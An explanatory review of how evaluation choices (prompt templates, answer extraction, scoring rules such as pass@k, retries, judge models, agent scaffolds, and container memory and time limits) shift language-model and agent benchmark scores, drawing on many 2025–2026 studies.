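*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that in early measurements, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that subtle changes in prompt format could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points across 53 tasks, but it reached 56 on one. Using larger models, adding worked examples and training models to follow instructions did not remove this sensitivity to format.

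Hua and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates each. When they scored Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct. Careful scoring rules can work as well as a language model. On a set of maths problems, scores were about equally stable when the researchers instead used software that recognises equivalent formulas.

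Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all twelve templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on only 52% of the questions. The gains and losses apparently cancel out over a whole test, but anyone who looks at single items should expect the results to change with the wording.

In tests of reasoning models, changing the prompt also had little effect on average scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, compares three open models under prompts that varied the wording, the level of detail, the position of the problem and the answer format. Each prompt's score was averaged over eight seeds to reduce random variation. On four tests covering science, maths, programming and general knowledge, the standard deviation across prompts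 was between 0.3 and 1.9 points.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test, using three prompts. The first contained just the question, the second added the role of an expert instructor with a prescribed method, and the third asked for only a single letter. Across these prompts, GPT-5's score ranged only from 98.6% to 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4's from 97.8% to 98.0%. Shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference either.

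Models that get almost everything right have little room to vary, so these two results are weaker evidence than they seem. But a small model with a middling score varied almost as little, from 56.6% to 57.9%. Results from Ku's other small model show how easily chance can be mistaken for a prompt effect. On a separate test of 77 questions, it scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, but on the 1,037 questions its scores were all between 61.7% and 63.2%.

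Berriche and colleagues found much larger effects when they examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The medians below cover only the models that each choice affected.

| What changed | Largest effect, in points | Median effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rule | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Comparing probabilities or reading written answers | 40.9 | 2.8 |
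| Mode of prompting | 40 | 7 |
| How scores on different tasks were combined | 70 | 33.5 |

In the first two rows, most models' scores barely changed, but at least one model's score fell sharply. Standardising the procedure wherever a benchmark allowed it moved nine of the ten models by three or more places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

*dQwen3.5* (2026) retested other teams' models with its own code. Across 18 scores, the median difference from the published figure was about two points. But on HumanEval, a programming test, Dream-7B scored 44.5% instead of the published 57.9%. The paper attributes this gap to different choices in generating the model's code or cleaning it up afterwards.

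With a recent reasoning model and a tolerant extractor, changing the prompt's wording usually moves the average score by a point or two. The large effects come from small models on short texts, or from prompts that elicit answers the extractor can't read, though GPT-5.4's sensitivity to prompt format on LegalBench suggests there are exceptions. An evaluator can catch many extraction failures by reading a few dozen replies and counting those in which the extractor found no answer. Running several templates gives a direct estimate of the remaining variation. The record must then include the exact text of every template, the worked examples in order, and the extractor's code.

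A better prompt for one task may be a worse one for another. Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, replaced prompts written for particular tasks with a generic set of rules for being helpful. The small model Llama 3 8B then got 18 of 20 data-extraction items right instead of all 20, but improved at following instructions. The numbers are too small to establish much, though the direction is plausible, since general rules can contradict a task's specific ones. (Whether each model should have its own prompt is a separate question, for a later section.)

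### From marks to one number

If a model attempts an item several times, the evaluator has to decide what counts as success. Suppose that *c* of *n* trials succeed. The mean accuracy for the item is

*c* / *n*.

A second measure, called pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

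The stricter rule requires all *k* attempts to succeed:

all-k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If 4 of 10 trials succeed, the headline result can be 40%, 98% or 3%, depending on the scoring rule. The mean is 0.40. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten trials, and only 6 of them contain no success, so pass@5, the chance that at least one of five trials succeeds, is 1 − 6/252, or 0.976. There are 120 ways to choose three trials, and 4 of them contain only successes, so the chance that all three succeed is 4/120, or 0.033.

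A simpler calculation treats 0.40 as the model's true success rate. It gives 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup> = 0.922 for at least one success in five trials and 0.4<sup>3</sup> = 0.064 for success in all of three. These values differ from the counting formulas' results because ten trials give a rough estimate of the true rate, and raising a rough estimate to a power introduces a bias. The counting formulas are correct on average if the trials are independent. The two methods converge as the number of trials grows.

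The evaluator averages the chosen measure over all the benchmark's items, and the choice of measure can decide which model scores higher. For example, a steady model might always solve the same 40% of items and never solve the rest, while an erratic model has a 40% chance of solving each item.

| Measure | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| At least one of 5 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
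| All of 3 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The erratic model is better for someone who can easily check answers and keep a good one, for example by running a program's tests. The steady model is better for handling customers' refunds, where the model gets one attempt per customer. A user can also take the most common of several answers, although a majority vote of five made no meaningful difference for Ku's reasoning models.

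Item scores also have to be combined across subjects. If a model gets 50% on a subject with 900 questions and 90% on one with 100, it has answered 54% of all questions correctly, but its average subject score is 70%. *FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reviewing financial risk, gives equal weight to each of 42 areas of knowledge, however many questions each has. It does not combine the scores on eleven practical tasks, because the tasks use different measures. Keeping those scores separate seems wise, given how much the combining rule mattered in the cybersecurity benchmarks.

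### Refusals, crashes and retries

Some trials produce no answer to mark because the model refuses, the connection fails, or the extractor finds nothing. Suppose that out of 100 trials, 70 answers are right, 20 are wrong and 10 are missing. The score is 70% if the missing answers count as failures, and 77.8% (70 out of 90) if they are left out.

Retrying unreadable items has nearly the same effect as excluding them. If the evaluator reruns the ten unreadable items once and the model has the same chances as before, seven will be right, two wrong and one unreadable, which raises the score to 77%. Further retries bring it towards 77.8%, so a protocol that says only "we retried failures" leaves several percentage points of the score unexplained. If unreadable replies mostly occur on hard items, for example because long reasoning hits the token cap, excluding those items overstates the model's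 accuracy even more. In the cybersecurity study, the rule on which replies to count changed scores on three benchmarks, by up to 99.8 points.

FinRiskAtlas takes the strict approach, giving each model one attempt at each item and keeping malformed or unreadable replies in the denominator. The score therefore measures whether the model gives a usable answer the first time, which a company would want to know before putting the model into a workflow. But a chance formatting mistake lowers the score as much as a wrong judgement, and Zhong and colleagues describe their results as estimates from single runs.

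Batzoglou (2026) was more lenient in *ReplaySCM*, a benchmark in which a model studies tables of data and writes the logical rules that produced them in executable form. Batzoglou reran some calls with the same prompt and settings to get a valid reply, and scored the final reply zero if it was still invalid. Validity never depended on whether the rules predicted the data correctly, so the reruns were not a search for a higher score. But the saved results have no uniform count of retries per item. GPT-5.4 has a validity rate of 100% on the main sets, but the records don't show how often it would have produced a valid reply on the first call. Batzoglou acknowledges that the published rates do not measure this.

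Both approaches are legitimate, since one tests reliability along with ability and the other is meant to exclude formatting mistakes. In either case, the record should include the number of attempts for every item and the reason for each retry. The acceptable reasons for a retry must be set in advance and be the same for every model. A lost connection is a good reason, but running out of tokens usually isn't, because the model used them up. In its tests of hosting companies, Epoch AI allowed three retries and then marked the item wrong, which at least set a definite limit.

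Refusals need a separate count because their meaning depends on the test. Commey separates refusals of requests that a model should refuse from refusals of harmless ones. The first kind is a success in a test of safe behaviour. But if the test measures whether a model knows enough to help with a cyberattack, marking a refusal as a wrong answer would understate the model's capability, and someone who got around the refusal would get a different result.

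### When a model does the marking

For essays, summaries and many practical tasks, an extractor can't determine whether an answer is good. Evaluators often use a judge model instead, which is a language model that receives the question, the answer and usually some criteria, and returns a mark. The judge has the same settings as any other model, including its version, prompt, temperature and token limit. Changing any of them can change the evaluated model's score, even if that model stays the same.

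How much the choice of judge matters depends on the task. Hua and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini mark the ARC-Challenge answers, and the average scores of all seven models differed by less than one point between the two judges. But these questions have a known correct option, so the judge only had to recognise it.

The judge's prompt matters much more when the judge has to compare quality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) first tested judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one of which had citations and source labels added. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the decorated answer in 85.8% of comparisons on one set of questions, when it should have declared a tie. Stricter instructions to ignore citations fixed this. The paper then tested pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but only the decorated one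 left out a step in the argument. Human annotators agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 of 100 pairs. Under stricter prompts, the judges began to call these pairs ties too. They still picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was clearly wrong, so a simple accuracy check would have missed the problem.

The researchers could largely avoid this by making two calls. The first would strip out the citation formatting while preserving the argument, and the second would compare the results. This costs more and adds a second prompt to the protocol.

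A judge model may also favour its own answers. FinRiskAtlas uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge three of its eleven practical tasks, so Zhong and colleagues exclude that model from the rankings that depend on its scores, leaving 32 of the 33 configurations in those rankings.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, published in September, offer a form for documenting all this ("LLJ" stands for "LLM as judge"). It has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge itself. For the final set-up, users should report:

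- the judge's model family, version and size, the date they accessed it, its sampling settings, and why they chose it
- whether the model is proprietary, whether they offer an open alternative, and whether their code is public
- every final prompt, including any criteria, examples or reference answers
- how they turned the judge's output into a score
- the cost in money or computing

On the card for the trial phase, users list the other models, prompts and settings they tried and the results they got. Without this, a reader can't tell whether they tried ten judges and kept the most generous one. On the last card, users describe how they checked the judge's marks, for instance against human marks, and any flaws they know of in the process. Chehbouni and colleagues want the marks checked again for each new use, because a judge that marks summaries well may be poor at spotting unsafe advice.

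The cards come from a review of existing research and practice rather than a trial with evaluators, so it is unclear how many people would answer all 45 questions. The parts most useful for repeating a run are the judge's exact version, prompts and settings, and the rule for processing its output. Keeping the original replies as well lets a later evaluator mark them again with another judge.

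## What does a scaffold do, and how much of a score comes from it?

A language model on its own can only read and write text. It can't open a file or run a test, and it retains nothing between replies. The scaffold makes up for these limits by running the model in a loop.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in one of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. A typical turn has six steps, and each involves settings that can change the score.

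1. The scaffold builds the context, which is the text the model will read. It joins general instructions, descriptions of the tools, the bug report and the history of earlier turns. The wording and length of the instructions and tool descriptions are settings. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this fixed part at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), 7,000 in OpenCode (an open-source product) and 800 in mini-SWE-agent (a deliberately simple scaffold).
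2. The scaffold calls the model. Inference settings such as temperature and reasoning effort reach the model only if the scaffold sends them. None of these three scaffolds sends a temperature, so the provider's default applies. Epoch AI notes that some agent tools fix or adjust the reasoning effort themselves, and the evaluator can't correct this.
3. The scaffold parses the reply to find out which tool the model wants to use. The settings are the format it accepts and its response to mistakes. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, comes with four scaffolds. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that one of them ends the whole attempt after a malformed tool request, while another tolerates the same error.
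4. The scaffold runs the tool, for example a search for a function's name, and collects the output. The settings include the choice of tools, the time limit for each command and the way errors are reported to the model. mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files.
5. The scaffold adds the output to the history, and may shorten or summarise the history if it has grown too long. The settings are the length at which this happens and what to keep. mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 attempts at hard tasks ended because the history no longer fitted into the context, though the other scaffolds failed most of those tasks too.
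6. The scaffold retries, continues or stops. The settings include the number of retries, the maximum number of steps and any checks on the final answer. When a reply hits the output cap, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe the loop as three procedures. At turn *t*, the state *s<sub>t</sub>* contains the history, the files and the remaining budget. The first procedure, *C*, builds the context *c<sub>t</sub>* from the state. The model π then chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, and the second procedure, *U*, carries it out, collects the output *o<sub>t</sub>* and updates the state:

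*c<sub>t</sub>* = *C*(*s<sub>t</sub>*),  *a<sub>t</sub>* ~ π(· | *c<sub>t</sub>*),  (*o<sub>t</sub>*, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) ~ *U*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*).

The third procedure decides when to stop. The model receives only *c<sub>t</sub>*, not the full state. If the scaffold cuts the line of test output that explains the bug, the model has to find that line again or guess the cause.

### The same model with different scaffolds

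Published scores for one model can differ a lot between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples, including one from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there with a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth of the leading models under SEAL. The figures come from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. They combine published results and are not from one controlled experiment, so other settings may also have differed.

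Even larger gaps appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of models tested with more than one scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that on one of its benchmarks, the 50-task SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for repairing software, and 34% with the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. The same switch lowered GPT-5's score from 46% to 12% and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large, even with only 50 tasks.

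These gaps mostly show the value of a specialised scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, gave their general-purpose scaffold the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. It did worse than SWE-Agent in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, and worse than a specialised scaffold in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. A poor connection between scaffold and benchmark can lower scores even more. Liu and Han cite an earlier test in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with minimal connecting code and 73.4% with the full version.

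Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models with each of the four τ-bench scaffolds on the same 15 retail tasks, making one attempt per task. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
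| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

These results are only weak evidence that the ranking of models depends on the scaffold. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet under Act and came last under ReAct, but the largest change for any model, 0.267, is only four tasks. When the researchers reran Sonnet with the tool-calling scaffold and changed nothing, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, which is half as large as the biggest scaffold effect in the table. No model had a statistically significant difference between its tool-calling and ReAct scores. However, ReAct scored lowest with all three models, which is mild evidence that it suits these tasks badly.

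### Comparing a change of scaffold with a rerun

Liu and Han tested seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks rated hardest. As a baseline, they also reran every model in at least one scaffold with nothing changed. They counted how many tasks switched between pass and fail from one run to another. For a typical pair of runs, 13% of the results differed when nothing had changed, 13% when the scaffold had changed, and 26% when the model had changed.

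Four of the models also attempted most of the remaining tasks. On those tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. For individual models, eight of the twelve comparisons between pairs of scaffolds ruled out a gap of more than five points.

The exceptions favoured different scaffolds. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points on the larger set of tasks. In 34 attempts, OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue after a reply hit the output cap, and 33 of those attempts failed. With another open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, averaged over two runs. An evaluator who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the scaffolds compare on the other.

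A single run can mislead even on a large set of tasks. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, its scores with the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode. That difference was statistically significant in the second run but not over both runs together.

For at least some models, the cost of a run depended more clearly on the scaffold than the score did. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt with Claude Code as with OpenCode, without a detectable improvement in its score.

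In *Harness or Model?* (2026), two models each attempted 80 private coding tasks with their developer's scaffold and with a neutral one, and again neither scaffold had a clear average advantage. These results are compatible with the 34-point gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard because Liu and Han compared three well-maintained products that people already use for coding, while the leaderboard compared a specialised scaffold with a general one.

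### Splitting the variation into parts

If several models each run with several scaffolds, the variation among the scores can be split into a model part, a scaffold part and an interaction. The interaction measures how much better or worse particular pairs do than their separate averages would suggest. Take two models and two scaffolds, with scores in percent:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
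|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Average | 55 | 47.5 | 51.25 |

Leaving chance aside, the score of model *m* with scaffold *s* is

*y<sub>ms</sub>* = μ + α<sub>*m*</sub> + β<sub>*s*</sub> + γ<sub>*ms*</sub>,

where μ is the overall average, α the model's effect, β the scaffold's effect and γ the interaction. The variance of the scores is the average of α², plus the average of β², plus the average of γ².

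The models' averages are 1.25 points below and above 51.25, so the model part is 1.25² = 1.56. The scaffolds' averages are 3.75 points above and below it, so the scaffold part is 3.75² = 14.06. If the effects added up, model A with scaffold X would score 51.25 − 1.25 + 3.75 = 53.75. It scores 60, which is 6.25 more. The other three scores are also 6.25 points above or below their predicted values, so the interaction part is 6.25² = 39.06.

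The three parts add up to the total variance of 54.69, and the interaction accounts for 71% of it. Model A wins by 10 points with scaffold X and loses by 15 with scaffold Y. Model B is slightly better on average, but the averages hide this reversal, which a user would need to know about.

Crediting the interaction to either the model or the scaffold would be arbitrary. Measuring how much each model's score varies between scaffolds and averaging the results gives 53.13, which is the scaffold part plus the interaction. Measuring how much scores vary between models on each scaffold and averaging those results gives 40.63, the model part plus the interaction. Wang and colleagues prove that both averages always include the interaction. Comparing 53.13 with the model part alone (1.56) would make scaffolds look overwhelmingly important, but comparing 40.63 with the scaffold part alone (14.06) would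 make models look much more important than scaffolds.

The interaction also limits how well a benchmark can rank models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models. Their measure is

(σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>MT</sub>/*n*) / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>MT</sub>/*n* + σ²<sub>MS</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>/*n*).

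Here σ²<sub>M</sub> is the variance due to consistent differences between models, σ²<sub>MT</sub> is the variance due to models doing better on some tasks than others, σ²<sub>MS</sub> is the variance due to models doing better with some scaffolds than others, σ²<sub>e</sub> is the remaining variance, and *n* is the number of tasks. A value near 1 means the two scaffolds would rank the models almost identically, while a value near 0 means one ranking would be little help in predicting the other.

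The estimates run from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95% intervals are wide (0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard) because most of the leaderboard's benchmarks had only two scaffolds. They don't overlap, so the two benchmarks probably differ. Online Mind2Web's estimate is likely low because Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with the other, a pattern Kapoor and colleagues had already noticed.

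Adding tasks doesn't help much here, because σ²<sub>MS</sub> is not divided by *n*. Hardy and colleagues also estimated the reliability of model rankings averaged over the scaffolds tested. On Online Mind2Web it was 0.148, and infinitely many similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems (one model with one scaffold) were much more reliable, at 0.935 or above on every benchmark. A leaderboard that is a good guide to which product to use can therefore still be a poor guide to which model is better.

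### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that when leading models of similar ability perform long tasks, scores often vary at least as much between scaffolds as between models. They would consider this claim refuted if a controlled experiment found a larger average variance between models than between scaffolds.

Their main theoretical argument comes from control engineering. The model receives only the information the scaffold passes to it, so the scaffold determines whether an agent keeps track of its goal and how quickly it learns of an error. A better model makes fewer errors, but they argue that it can't make up for missing feedback. But a strong model with a command line can create much of its own feedback, for example by rerunning the tests, and Liu and Han's results with mini-SWE-agent suggest that this often works.

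Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because the three models were within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard, and built three scaffolds:

- The minimal scaffold kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool.
- The improved scaffold summarised old steps, retrieved relevant ones and retried some failures up to three times.
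- The full scaffold also checked the agent's work at each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

Each model attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice with each scaffold. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

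The variance between scaffolds averaged 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance between models, 2.37. Of the three parts, the models contribute 0.56, the scaffolds 16.67 and the interaction 1.81.

The experiment shows that a scaffold can change a score a lot. All three models gained between 8.5 and 13 points from the full scaffold, and such large gains in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. But the ratio of 7.8 largely follows from the design. The researchers picked models that were known to be close and built scaffolds that were meant to differ, so the comparison was bound to favor the scaffolds. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that there is no agreed way to sample scaffolds and that they judged the models' similarity from a leaderboard whose scores also depend on scaffolds.

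The scaffolds may also have lowered the models' scores. Every attempt was limited to 50 steps and every reply to 4,096 tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% even with the full scaffold. In Liu and Han's experiment, which used nearly the whole benchmark, the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved between 63% and 68% of the tasks, depending on which of the three ordinary products it used. The two sets of tasks aren't identical, but a small model wouldn't normally be expected to match GPT-5.4. Tight limits could also have made the three models look more alike than they are.

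Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that two models changed order between scaffolds in six of nine possible cases. Three of the six changes depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200. The repeat runs were also surprisingly steady, differing by at most one point. If results had changed as often as in Liu and Han's reruns on the larger set of tasks, differences of two or three points would have been normal. The experiment therefore needs repeating, preferably with scaffolds that people use in practice.

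*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The paper shares several authors with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. Every model used both its developer's own scaffold and Terminus-2, which works with models from any developer. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the largest difference between models was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the largest difference between scaffolds (0.087).

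This study has the opposite bias. Its models range from GPT-5-nano, which is small and cheap, to Claude Opus 4.6, so we would expect large differences between them. It also has only four scaffolds, and three of those ran only their own developer's models.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger experiment, and it shows how strongly the scaffold's share of the score depends on which models are tested. It ran ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks, with each combination run once per task. The next table splits the variance in its results, and in those of the two smaller experiments, into the same three parts as before.

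| Results | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 3 models and 3 scaffolds | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
| τ-bench retail tasks, 3 models and 4 scaffolds | 19.1 | 70.1 | 10.5 |
| Yao and colleagues, 10 models and 7 scaffolds | 27.3 | 5.9 | 19.9 |
| Yao and colleagues, without the 2 locally run models | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

With all ten models, the model part is more than four times the scaffold part. Without Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers ran on their own machines, the two parts are almost equal and the interaction is larger than either. Much of the change comes from Qwen, which scored 65.1 with OpenCode but 25.9 with another scaffold, Goose. The figures in the table are not corrected for chance, which can inflate all three parts. This matters most for τ-bench, which has 15 tasks.

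Yao and colleagues also found that the scores of models with higher averages generally varied less between scaffolds. This supports the view that better models depend less on their scaffolds, but only when tasks are scored with partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average of the ten models, yet the share of tasks it completed perfectly still varied by 9 percentage points between scaffolds.

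In the medical study by Wang and colleagues, the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance. The study used five open models, five scaffolds, three repetitions and the same server software throughout. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer at all than in the quality of the answers. Part of the apparent difference in ability may therefore come from agents that ran out of time or stopped too early.

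How much of a score comes from the scaffold depends on which models and scaffolds are compared, so no general answer seems possible. The model usually matters more than the scaffold when the models differ greatly in ability, but a badly suited scaffold can easily outweigh the difference between closely matched models. Switching between good coding scaffolds probably changes scores by only a few points on average, though the effect is occasionally large for particular models.

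An evaluator can measure how much the scaffold affects the scores of the models being tested. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend using at least two models and two scaffolds, with the tasks, budgets and grading held constant. Their minimum design doesn't include reruns, but Liu and Han's results show why it should. Running each of the four model-scaffold pairs twice doubles the cost, but it gives the evaluator a way to tell an interaction between model and scaffold from chance.

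## Do the machine, the time limit and the internet belong in the protocol?

An agent's attempt at a task can fail because the machine runs out of memory, the time limit expires or a download doesn't arrive. So two evaluators with the same model, scaffold and tasks can get different scores if their machines differ.

### One agent on six machines

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. Each runs in a container, an isolated section of a computer with its own files, and the benchmark specifies how much of the computer's memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks in its runs were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

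To find out how much the machine mattered, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six configurations with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The configurations ranged from giving each container exactly the stated resources, and killing it if it used more, to setting no cap.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| As stated, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
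| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to as much as three times the stated amount made crashes much rarer but didn't clearly improve the success rate. Chance alone would produce a difference in success rate at least as large as the one observed about 40% of the time. Judging from the runs, the reason seems to be that most of the attempts that crashed weren't heading toward a correct solution anyway.

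Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every avoided error had become a success, that would leave about two points of the gain unexplained. The extra resources must also have let the agent solve tasks in ways that were impossible before.

Anthropic's other models showed an effect in the same direction, though its size varied. Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously. It also ran 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because these tasks need less memory.

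Extra processor cores can make a task fail. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, had to reduce the number of cores visible in one Terminal-Bench task because the software started so many parallel jobs that it ran out of memory. In other tasks, a missing package of system utilities crashed the agent. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's repairs to the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

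### Two numbers for memory

The software that runs containers has separate settings for the guaranteed allocation, which is the amount of resources it reserves for a container in advance, and the kill limit, which is the amount at which it terminates the container. Anthropic and the company that hosts the containers for the official leaderboard followed the same specification but enforced it differently. Anthropic had set both values to the benchmark's stated figure, while the hosting company let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

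Setting the two numbers equal kills sound attempts because agents use memory in short bursts. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured memory every second while Claude Code worked on 144 programming tasks without any limits. The scaffold used a steady 185 MB or so. Running tests or installing packages pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. In the most extreme case, average use was 264 MB and the peak was 4,060 MB, 15.4 times as much.

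A kill limit near the average would have ended that attempt. Reserving the peak amount throughout would have left more than 90% of the memory idle. A modest allocation with a higher kill limit avoids both problems, as long as the containers on one computer don't all peak at the same time. Past runs don't reliably predict what an agent will need, since the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds in three runs and ended with a different solution each time.

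Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state both a resource allocation and a kill limit for every task. The gap between them should be wide enough to allow brief bursts of extra use, but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the stated resources met this test, but other benchmarks need their own measurements.

The record also has to include whether anything enforces the limit. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, each container has a recorded memory limit of 8 GiB but can use more. The prompt gives the amount of memory available, so anyone who changes the limit has to change the prompt too, or the agent will plan around the wrong amount.

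### How a memory limit favours a strategy

One Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

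A tight limit therefore rewards models that happen to use the lean approach, though a programmer with an ordinary laptop would probably accept either solution. Anthropic considers it legitimate to test with either a tight or a generous limit, which seems right, but a score reported without the limit doesn't show which one the evaluator used.

Memory and time limits can greatly affect how models compare. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times with the benchmark's memory and time limits and five times without them. Removing the limits typically added 5 to 10 points, but some models gained much more than others. The table shows four of the models, with scores in percent.

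| Model | With limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6 | 66.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6 | 43.4 |

GPT-5.2 was level with Gemini 3 Flash under the limits and 8.3 points ahead without them. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the 8.3-point lead probably reflects a real difference. Most companies publish results from runs with the limits, but the published figures for the Qwen models are from runs without them.

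Gupta and colleagues removed the memory and time limits together, so their scores don't separate the two effects. But most of the gains came from a few tasks that had repeatedly run out of time, which suggests time mattered more.

### A slow scaffold can look like a weak one

A time limit normally includes time spent waiting for the model's server, repeating failed requests and downloading packages. Gupta and colleagues point out that running several tasks on one computer splits its network connection between them, which slows the downloads and leaves less time for the work. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, although it did not measure this formally.

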